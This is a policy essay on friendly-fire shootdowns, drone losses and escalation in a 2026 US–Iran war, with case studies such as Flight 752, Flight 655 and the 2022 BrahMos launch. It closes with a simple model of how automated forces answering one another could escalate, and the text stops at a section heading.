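Around 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

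On 3 March, people familiar with the episode said that ground-based fire was no longer the leading explanation for the downing of the US F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Many people had assumed that a Patriot battery was responsible, as in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) later based a warning about automated weapons on that assumption, though it has no evidence that AI was involved.

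They suspected a Kuwaiti fighter instead. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. An unverified video appears to show F/A-18 and F-15E aircraft close together. The small explosion suggests a heat-seeking missile, which the F-15E has no sensor to warn of. That may be why the jet in an earlier video was flying straight and level when it was hit.

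Under standard procedure, the pilot should have sent an IFF query and, if he got no friendly reply, identified the aircraft by sight. Either step should have stopped him. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, but at the range in the video he could presumably see what he was shooting at. A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone (*Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, 2026) that he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake, unless a controller on the ground had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had "seen what he wanted to see".

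A pilot who already expects an enemy can misidentify an aircraft even by sight. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for enemy aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people. But the same mistake three times in a row remains very hard to explain. The War Zone raises the possibility that the pilot attacked on purpose, though it finds that hard to believe and nobody has published evidence for it.

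Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because a day earlier an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. Iranian jets were also a threat, and a Qatari F-15 shot down two that week. In June, three men with hidden faces said on Iranian state television that they had flown two old F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb an American camp in Kuwait, and that their raid had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports this only as their claim. He also describes the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. That account rests on anonymous sources and a few videos.

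Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September. Neither government appears to have published its findings. If the reports are right, a person chose to fire each time, and the three losses are a cluster with a single cause, which the independence assumption does not account for.

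### The F-16 near Hormuz, 4 December 2026

Separate commands cannot explain the most recent case. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected off the coast of Oman and survived. On 6 December Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", the result of a preliminary investigation, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

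WSB Radio's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) notes that the announcement did not make clear whether a weapon had hit the jet. The Pentagon's spokesman also said that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as the department's term for engaging its own or allied forces. The new term is vaguer, since it could also describe the strike on the school in Minab.

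The best public explanation comes from the New York Times and predates the official confirmation. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) relays that Iran had been firing drones and cruise missiles at ships, and that the pilot of a second F-16 on patrol may have aimed at a cruise missile without realising he was locked on to the other F-16. If so, the pilot decided to fire at one target while his weapon was locked on to another. In 1996, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri similarly locked on to the plane towing its target instead of the target itself.

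Two jets from one air force would normally have the same codes, orders and data links. So did the Gettysburg and the fighters it fired at. When that shootdown seemed inexplicable, the Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* (2024) noted that a carrier's escorts stay linked by radar and radio. Corridors and altitude blocks are little help to a fighter that has to chase a cruise missile wherever it goes. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, a US official told CNN that near misses between American forces had been "common" in the strait, because escorts must get close to drones and missiles in flight and then find it hard to tell "what's what". A military that recorded every near miss could estimate its own error rate without waiting to lose another aircraft.

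For about a day, the United States suspected Iran of shooting down the F-16. JNS's *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was treating the loss as a probable Iranian missile shot. *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026) reports that Mehr, an Iranian news agency, claimed the shootdown for Iran and then withdrew the claim. Iran's military blamed a second American F-16. US intelligence had seen no launch flashes on the ground and had intercepted communications in which Iranian officials asked who had shot the plane down.

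The delay matters because in June, after an Army helicopter went down off Oman, President Trump blamed Iran and American aircraft bombed the country (Toropin and Finley, 2026, *F-16 goes down over Strait of Hormuz*). A coordination failure within one force can therefore widen a war with another if the wrong side is blamed.

### Airliners under active air defences

Civil aircraft depend on somebody closing the airspace in time.

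On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a counterattack. It kept its airspace open to airliners, and the military cleared departures from Tehran one at a time. A few hours later Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off, and a Revolutionary Guard crew near the airport shot it down with two short-range missiles, killing all 176 people aboard.

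Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees and an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be flying towards Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it regarded the Iranian account as incomplete and blamed senior officials as well as the operator. That blame seems fair, because keeping an airport open next to an alerted battery left the operator's reading of his screen as the last safeguard. Clearing each flight with the military did little good because it did not stop him from firing.

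The second airliner, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024 while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. An air-defence missile damaged the plane, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles aimed at drones had exploded about ten metres from the plane. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, complained that Russia had closed the airspace only after the plane was hit.

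Russia has an established procedure, called "Carpet", for clearing civil traffic from the sky during an attack. The order takes time to reach every pilot, while a drone raid can begin without warning. Closing the airspace whenever drones might come would shut airports for much of a long war, so governments put it off. An airliner already on approach when the raid starts is most at risk because it is flying low and slowly, like many of the drones.

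### What faster weapons would change

A person ordered or fired the shots from the Hessen and near Tehran and, by all reports, those over Kuwait. The same is probably true in the F-16 case, though Central Command has not described the other aircraft's part. Russia has not explained who or what chose the target near Grozny. No autonomous weapon is known to have selected the wrong target in any of these cases, and they are poor evidence of how often one would do so.

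An automatic system on either the Gettysburg or the Hessen would have had the same gaps in its information as the crew. On the Hessen, it could also have fired without asking anyone. That would not have changed much for the Reaper, since asking did not identify it, but in other cases a headquarters does know whose aircraft it is.

More uncrewed craft also mean more encounters. If the number of craft in an area doubles and each can meet any other, possible encounters roughly quadruple. In the earlier example, 500 encounters a day would become 2,000, and the average would rise from 1.8 wrongful shots a year to 7.3. To keep the risk the same, the rate of wrongful shots per encounter would have to fall to a quarter of what it was.

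Software would probably also make errors cluster more, because ships with the same faulty update would make the same mistake on the same night, whereas different crews misread a screen in different ways. When a force realises its error, the order to stop still has to reach whoever is firing. That was slow even within the Gettysburg's own strike group, and a pilot from another air force may not be on the same radio channel.

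Machines could help with this last problem. A network could send a "hold fire" order to every launcher in under a second, and could block any shot at a position where a partner has reported a friendly craft. Such a block would have protected the Reaper, and perhaps the F-16 if its reported position was accurate enough. It would have protected an airliner only if the network also received civil traffic data, which is technically easy to add because airliners broadcast their positions.

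The partners would have to report every flight, including those they now keep secret, and an enemy who broke into the network would get a map of all of them. A command could reveal less by answering only "do not fire at this" when a partner asks about a particular track. But that answer would still confirm that something secret is there, and the method works only if the weapon holds fire until the answer arrives.

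## How states respond to a lost drone or a wrongful shot

A government that loses a drone, or finds that its own forces have hit the wrong target, usually has to respond before it knows exactly what happened. If the other side misreads that response, the incident can escalate into wider fighting.

### What an uncrewed craft signals

A state may think it risks very little by sending a drone, since nobody is aboard, and may fly it closer to a rival's coast than it would fly a crewed aircraft. The rival sees an intrusion and can't tell from radar whether the drone is taking pictures, choosing targets for an attack or carrying explosives. Shooting it down won't kill anyone, so firing may look like the cautious choice. Each side can believe it is being careful and consider the other reckless, which can lead to inadvertent escalation.

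On 3 February 2026, a few weeks before the war with Iran, an American F-35C shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone that was flying towards the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*, the drone was probably unarmed, and Iranian media said it was on a surveillance mission. US Central Command cited uncertainty about the drone's mission as one reason for firing. NATO countries treat drones differently from crewed aircraft. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO jets intercepted them without firing.

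A drone's owner can also deny having lost anything. In July 2019 the United States said the assault ship Boxer had brought down one Iranian drone over the Strait of Hormuz and had "engaged" a second. Iran denied losing any, according to Military Times' *US Central Command now says it ‘engaged’ 2 Iranian drones, not 1* (2019). If Iran was lying, it avoided having to respond by denying the loss. A government can hardly deny losing an aircraft when the pilot is dead or in prison.

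Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, pointed out in 2023 that the Navy expected some of its nominally uncrewed vessels to carry small crews for years, possibly decades. An attacker could therefore kill sailors while believing the vessel was empty, and the sailors' government might not believe that the attacker didn't know they were aboard.

### Experiments on drone losses

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond less harshly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance plane over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator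 drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Three of the four drone teams still worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and one planned to threaten force if Katunia did it again.

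Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven and only one gives this result.

The games could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of losing one, because everyone on the MC-12 died. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers, varying whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers could choose no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

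The participants all came from the American military, but presidents usually decide on reprisals, and they also have to think about voters. Each game ended with the team's recommendation, so nobody learned how Katunia would have replied or what the team would have done after losing a third drone. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses. Real governments don't always strike back after losing a crew. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack.

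Panter doubts that findings about aircraft apply to ships and submarines. Many of the uncrewed vessels the US Navy is developing are scouts that will work in groups with crewed ships. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want to blind the fleet first, so a commander who loses a scout has to consider whether a war has just started, even if no one died.

### Milder responses and more encounters

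Milder responses to each incident can still lead to more fighting overall if they encourage more incidents. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people who are insured against a loss take more risks. Panter warns that a navy that sees its uncrewed vessels as less escalatory may send them closer to an adversary's defences, which may lead the adversary to expect an attack. In Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?*, the security scholar Michael Klare argues similarly that Chinese officials would not know what American uncrewed vessels were doing and would have to assume the worst.

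Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), his early summary of the games, already noted that states may send drones into contested areas more often and that shooting at them is a relatively safe way to signal opposition. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), argues that drones encourage governments to use force but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into larger conflicts. Alnajar, who reviewed the book, reports that officers surveyed for it were five times as likely to shoot down an uncrewed Iranian Shahed 129 as an equally threatening crewed Su-25. He objects that the book never weighs more frequent use of force against less escalation to judge the effect on overall violence.

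The calculation would look like this:

Expected reprisals = missions × chance that a craft is shot down × chance that a loss leads to strikes

| Illustrative case | Missions | Chance of being shot down | Chance that a loss leads to strikes | Expected reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| Drones, same number of missions | 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Drones, three times as many missions | 300 | 10% | 5% | 1.5 |

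These figures are invented, except that drones are five times as likely as crewed aircraft to be shot down, which comes from the survey. If commanders fly no more missions than before, switching to drones halves the number of reprisals. If they fly three times as many, reprisals rise by half, even though each drone loss is a tenth as likely to cause one as the loss of a crewed aircraft. For reprisals to stay level at that pace, the chance of strikes after a drone loss would have to fall to about 3.3%, a fifteenth of the figure for crewed aircraft.

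Nobody has measured these rates for real forces. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* concluded that how drones affect escalation was not well or consistently understood.

### The RQ-4 in 2019 and the MQ-9 in 2023

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down an RQ-4, a $130 million American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump ordered strikes in response but cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, according to The Forge, an Australian military journal. He said the strikes would have killed about 150 people and that this would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

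A Revolutionary Guard commander said the next day that an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If he was telling the truth, Iran fired at the RQ-4 because it had no crew, and the United States held back for the same reason, so both arguments are right about this case.

Trump had already ordered the strikes, however, and if he had not changed his mind, people would now cite this case as proof that losing a drone can lead to bombing. The Forge counts the cyberattack as escalation into another domain, while Lin-Greenberg counts it as restraint. Restraint seems the better description, since the alternative was an air strike that would have killed people.

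On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one of them hit its propeller. The drone then went down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone the next day, the United States released the drone's video, and neither side responded with force.

Panter and The Forge both infer that the Russians took the risk because no American lives were at stake. This is plausible, but neither cites a Russian account of the decision, and Panter notes that Russian aircraft also nearly shot down a crewed British RC-135 surveillance plane in late 2022.

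In February 2018 a drone set off a larger fight when Iran launched an armed one from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from, and Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response, even though the F-16's pilot survived. Sending the drone started the exchange, as the moral hazard argument would predict, but the biggest escalation came after the loss of a crewed jet. Israel's first strike responded to an intrusion rather than the loss of its own drone, a situation Lin-Greenberg's games did not test.

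### Uncrewed craft in the 2026 war

The war with Iran has brought many more drone losses, and the United States has not always shown restraint. On the last weekend of May, during the ceasefire, Iran shot down an American MQ-1. ABP Live's *US Strikes Iranian Radar, Drone Control Sites After MQ-1 Downing* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard said the drone had entered Iranian airspace on a hostile mission, while the United States said it had been over international waters. American fighters destroyed Iranian air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) describes the strikes as a response to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown, so the drone was not the only reason.

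On 2 June Iran fired two missiles at Kuwait and three at Bahrain, none of which hit their targets, and American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran was retaliating for the weekend's strikes.

The United States lost an Apache helicopter on 8 June, though both crew members survived. According to KPBS's *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after Apache helicopter downing* (2026), American forces struck air defences, ground control stations and radar sites, and Iran then fired at bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. The United States had chosen much the same kinds of target after losing the uncrewed MQ-1. The comparison is rough, but the United States struck both times, whereas in Lin-Greenberg's games the decision to strike depended on whether the lost aircraft had a crew.

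The two incidents suggest that a government already exchanging fire with a rival may treat a lost drone as enough reason to bomb that rival. Two cases can't refute the experiments, in which participants considered a single loss in a crisis short of war.

Most lost drones have probably brought no separate reprisal. By 20 October the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have shot down 54 MQ-9s since February, or about one every four days, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran downs US drone over Strait of Hormuz*. On 22 November it claimed its 20th MQ-1, and its fourth drone in 24 hours (Yeni Şafak, *Iran's Guard claims it downed US MQ-1 drone east of Hormuz*). These numbers may be inflated, but even if only a quarter of the claims are true, drone losses had become fairly routine. Iran treats the flight itself as the offence. When it claimed to have shot down an MQ-9 on 26 May, it also reserved the right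 to respond to any American violation of the ceasefire, according to Dincel (2026), in *Iran says it downed US drone, forced other aircraft to retreat*.

It can be hard to establish whether an underwater drone was attacked at all. On 8 September Iran said that it had captured an American uncrewed submarine, a Dive-LD, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon replied that the craft had malfunctioned more than a day earlier (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). Iran described a complex intelligence operation and released pictures, while the United States called the craft an older, defective model with no classified sonar or radar (The Indian Express, 2026, *Iran captures US underwater drone near Hormuz amid ‘biggest wave of attacks’*). Each government had an obvious reason to prefer its own version. The American version also made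 it easier to do nothing, because a breakdown doesn't call for a reprisal.

The strike on the suspected minelaying boat on 29 November is one of the few cases at sea. The Times of Israel's *US forces strike Iranian drone attempting to drop sea mines* (2026) reports that, according to US Central Command, its forces watched the Revolutionary Guard launch the boat and an aircraft destroyed it before it laid any mines. Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines* dates the strike to 28 November. Central Command published video of the strike, but the claim that the boat was about to lay mines comes only from Central Command.

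The United States would probably have sunk the boat even with a crew aboard, since Trump's April order covered any Iranian boat laying mines. The lack of a crew mattered more afterwards, because Iran had no deaths to avenge. Reports of the strike mention no Iranian reprisal, and four days later American aircraft destroyed another such boat. This fits Lin-Greenberg's prediction of frequent but milder clashes rather well. Iran can also afford to continue. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses told Newsweek that it can buy more uncrewed craft than crewed ones.

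### How Iran read the downing of Flight 655

Governments find it much harder to overlook a wrongful shot that kills people. On 3 July 1988, within hours of the USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, President Reagan expressed deep regret but called the shot a proper defensive action. Admiral Crowe told reporters that the airliner had been descending and had been outside its air corridor. Both of Crowe's claims were wrong, and Iran could know this because its own controllers had handled the flight.

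Iran's leaders concluded that the United States had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 deliberately. According to The Forge, Ayatollah Khomeini, the Supreme Leader, urged Iranians to go to the front and "fight against America". The Forge is right that Iran mistook an error for an attack, but the crew of the USS Vincennes made the error, not an automated system as The Forge suggests.

Despite Khomeini's words, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war fully, which would have made it unwinnable. Iran was already losing ground to Iraq, so it is hard to know how much the shootdown influenced the decision. But if those historians are right, Iran held back because it was exhausted, and a stronger country with the same belief might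 have attacked.

The United States was slow to take the remaining steps. In August it published a censored version of the Navy's inquiry, which corrected the false details. The captain later received a medal for his time in command, which offended many Iranians. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. In 1996 the United States settled a case Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Iranian leaders still often bring up the shootdown.

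Iraq handled its mistaken 1987 attack on the USS Stark better. It quickly apologised and later paid about $27 million to the families of the sailors it had killed. However, the United States favoured Iraq over Iran at the time and had good reason to accept the explanation; it might well have rejected the same apology from Iran.

### The BrahMos launch of 2022

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It flew about 124 km into Pakistan in under four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody, but damaged some property.

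Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, but India did not tell Pakistan what it was. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the following evening. On 11 March India admitted firing the missile by accident. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. People familiar with the events told Bloomberg at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the flight seemed wrong. They also said that India had not used the hotline between the two militaries, although the Indian air force had quickly shut down missile systems to prevent another launch.

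Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India did not agree. Pakistan also asked why India had not informed it immediately, and whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India first blamed a technical fault. Five months later, in August, it blamed human error and dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

Pakistan had already held its fire for two days before India's admission, so the admission can't explain its restraint. Pakistan had seen a single missile with nothing following it, which would be an unlikely way to start a war. Suppose its officers at first thought an attack and an accident equally likely, and that a second missile would follow within minutes in 90% of attacks but only 1% of accidents. If no second missile came, the odds would be about 10 to 1 that the first was an accident (0.99 ÷ 0.1), but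 if one did come, they would be 90 to 1 that it was an attack (0.9 ÷ 0.01). These inputs are invented to illustrate how much the assessment can depend on what happens in the minutes after the first shot.

### Steps for containing an incident

The most urgent step after a wrongful shot is to stop firing, because a second shot makes any later explanation much harder to believe. Shutting down its missile systems was probably the most useful thing India did that evening.

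The next step is to contact the other side, ideally within minutes, while it is still deciding how to respond. The caller only needs to say that their side fired the missile unintentionally and that nothing else is coming, even if the cause is still unknown. India said nothing, so Pakistan had to work this out from radar.

A public admission can come a little later and should include only what the government has confirmed. In 1988 the United States did well to admit within hours that it had shot down an Iranian airliner, but it added details that the Iranians could see were false. Sharing data helps most when the other side can check it against its own records. Iran could have compared the American ship's record of the airliner's altitude with what its own controllers had seen.

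An investigation is more convincing if someone other than the side that fired takes part. Governments resist this because it exposes secrets and mistakes, and India resisted it when Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry. Compensation does little to reduce the immediate danger, but it shows that the state meant its admission. The United States lost much of that effect over Flight 655 by paying after eight years and denying liability.

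None of these steps is strictly necessary, since neither the United States nor India took them all promptly and neither incident led to a wider war. The reasons to take them are that Pakistan reportedly came close to firing back and that Iran's suspicion has lasted so long. They also suit a wrongful shot better than a lost drone. If a government has shot down a rival's drone and the rival is pretending not to have noticed, a public admission may force the rival to respond, so a private message is safer.

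### What autonomy changes

A government can cease fire only if it can communicate with its weapons. An uncrewed boat that has lost its radio link may continue its mission for days after the order to stop. Panter points out that a government might even want this, because it could send a craft that nobody can recall towards a blockade and leave the other side to either fire first or let it through. A rival would find it hard to tell such a craft from one with a remote operator, and the owner might lie about which it was. Being able to recall a weapon also has a drawback, because a government that could have stopped an attack and didn't will struggle to call it an accident.

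Autonomy also makes a second shot weaker evidence of an attack, because faulty software may repeat its error on the next target or in every craft that runs it. In the BrahMos example, an accident led to a second launch only one time in a hundred, so a second shot moved the odds from even to 90 to 1 in favour of an attack (0.9 ÷ 0.01). If a software fault leads to a second shot half the time, that shot moves the odds only to 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). But the rival would have to know this about the software and work out what it implies while under fire.

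Logs could help to prove an error, as the Vincennes's tapes did. They can record what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and whether a person gave the order. But the side that fired usually holds the logs. It could have altered them, and it may not want to reveal how well its sensors work. As a partial solution, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the log within hours, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. It could then show the full log to a neutral investigator, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was published, but not that nobody had falsified it before then.

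Logs may be hardest to get from craft that spend weeks at sea. Panter notes that a drone aircraft returns within hours and technicians can examine it, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to find out whether a failure came from a broken part or a cyberattack. The evidence may be lost if the vessel sinks, and a rival that recovers the vessel also gets the evidence. Iran may therefore know better than the public whether the Dive-LD was already disabled.

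Even a genuine log may not convince a rival that the weapon fired on its own. It can show that no person approved the shot, but people still wrote the software and sent the weapon there. Panter writes that the more autonomously a vessel operates, the easier it is to attribute its behaviour to its programming and the harder it is to tell what people intended. A government could also order an attack and blame the software. A rival would invite such attacks if it always accepted this excuse, but might start a war over a real fault if it never did. India's change of explanation in 2022 gives rivals some reason to doubt a government's first account.

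A government's claim that its weapon fired in error is more credible if the government gives up something valuable to support it. For example, it could stop using every weapon of the same type until it has found the fault, which a government that had planned the attack would be reluctant to do. But a government at war might be just as reluctant after a genuine error, especially if the same type of weapon was protecting its ships.

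## When automated forces react to one another

Pakistan had two days to work out how to interpret India's stray missile, and the governments in the war with Iran have usually taken hours or days to respond to each other's attacks. In both cases, people decided on each step. If weapons on both sides could respond to each other on their own, one mistaken shot could lead to several rounds of fire before anyone in authority heard about it.

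### The argument for a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Washington think tank CNAS, has worked on this danger for a decade. His paper *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined the risk of catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. In *Foreign Policy* (2018), he compared the danger to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs make prices plunge within minutes, and called the military equivalent a "flash war".

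*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how two automated forces might start shooting at each other. During a crisis, two rivals have swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that does not respond until an attack is certain may be destroyed, so its software has to make it evade or shoot back within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction could trigger that response. Each side can test its own swarm but not how it interacts with the enemy's, so nobody knows beforehand how the two programs will behave together. EFF, an American digital-rights group, considers such interactions impossible to model and calls them the greatest risk of military AI.

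Governments might accept this risk because they fear being slower than a rival. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might delegate more, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that this competition is not an arms race, but that believing it is one is itself a risk because it can lead states to cut corners on testing. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. He expects the shift to such warfare to take decades, according to a summary by his interviewer, Rodriguez.

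There is no public record of opposing autonomous weapons escalating a fight by themselves. The Forge noted that a Center for Naval Analyses report, which judged automated systems likely to escalate conflicts, was largely conceptual and had no real cases to support it. Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accept that their argument applies only when both sides have such weapons, since a side without them still responds at human speed.

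### Where the stock-market comparison fails

American share prices collapsed within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. High-speed trading programs played an essential part. The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, even if each follows rules that seemed sensible on their own.

Slow machines can also run out of control if nobody is watching them, as in Altmann and Sauer's other example. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price just below the other seller's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round of repricing raised both prices by roughly 27%. This went on for weeks, and either seller could have stopped it after a look at the listing.

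In a stock market, however, the exchanges have authority over all the traders. In 2010 the main futures exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Traders had to accept these decisions because they were trading on the exchanges' own computers. A missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, points out that war has no equivalent of an exchange, since no authority above the warring states can halt both sides' weapons.

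The comparison with automated trading also exaggerates the danger in one way, because a trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a missile takes time to arrive and a launcher holds only a few.

During the Cold War, people on each side could stop a false alarm from leading to an attack. American and Soviet systems gave false warnings of nuclear attack several times, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because somebody had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of an American attack on his screen and reported it as a malfunction. Long-range missiles take up to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to check a warning, but there would be no time to check if two swarms were a few kilometres apart.

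### A model of forces answering one another

Suppose that several armed forces share an area and that each answers every other force's last action with strength k. If k is 0.3, ten shots from one force draw three from each of the others. With n forces, the total number of shots changes each round by this factor:

Growth per round = k × (n − 1)

The exchange grows if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When k is 0.3, the factor is 0.6 for three forces, so their exchange dies out, and 1.2 for five forces, so theirs grows. With three forces, all the later rounds together add only 1.5 times the shots fired in the first.

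Suppose also that people can intervene after ten minutes. The table gives the level of fire at that point as a multiple of the first round.

| Forces (k = 0.3) | Growth per round | Ten-minute rounds | Two-minute rounds | Thirty-second rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 38 |

With five forces and ten-minute rounds, people face an exchange that is 1.2 times its original size after ten minutes. With thirty-second rounds, it is about 38 times its original size by then, because 20 rounds have passed. Speed alone does not cause this growth, since faster rounds make an exchange among three or four forces die out sooner. A government would therefore want to know k before worrying about speed, but it can't, because k depends partly on a rival's secret software.

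Adding forces raises the factor even if none of them becomes more aggressive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) discusses wars that draw in many outsiders, such as Sudan's, where it counts six foreign states. Kempkey and her colleagues argue that the great powers contained their proxy wars during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide and because patrons and local allies were only loosely connected. Faster weapons would give leaders less time and connect patrons and allies more closely. The argument is based on history, and the paper does not measure the effect.

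The formula assumes that each force responds to fire from every other force, including its allies. If the five forces are split into two allies against three, and each responds only to its enemies, the volume of fire is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, over two rounds, and the exchange dies out. If the forces stop recognising their allies and respond to their fire too, the factor returns to 1.2 per round. In this model, a failure of identification friend or foe (IFF) can therefore make a clash grow when it would otherwise have ended by itself.

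When there are only two rivals, they escalate only if k is above 1, meaning that each hits back harder than it was hit. People can do this without machines. On 8 July 2026 the United States struck 80 targets in Iran and Iran attacked 85 American sites. By that count k would be slightly above 1, though the number of targets is a poor measure of damage.

### What would stop the growth

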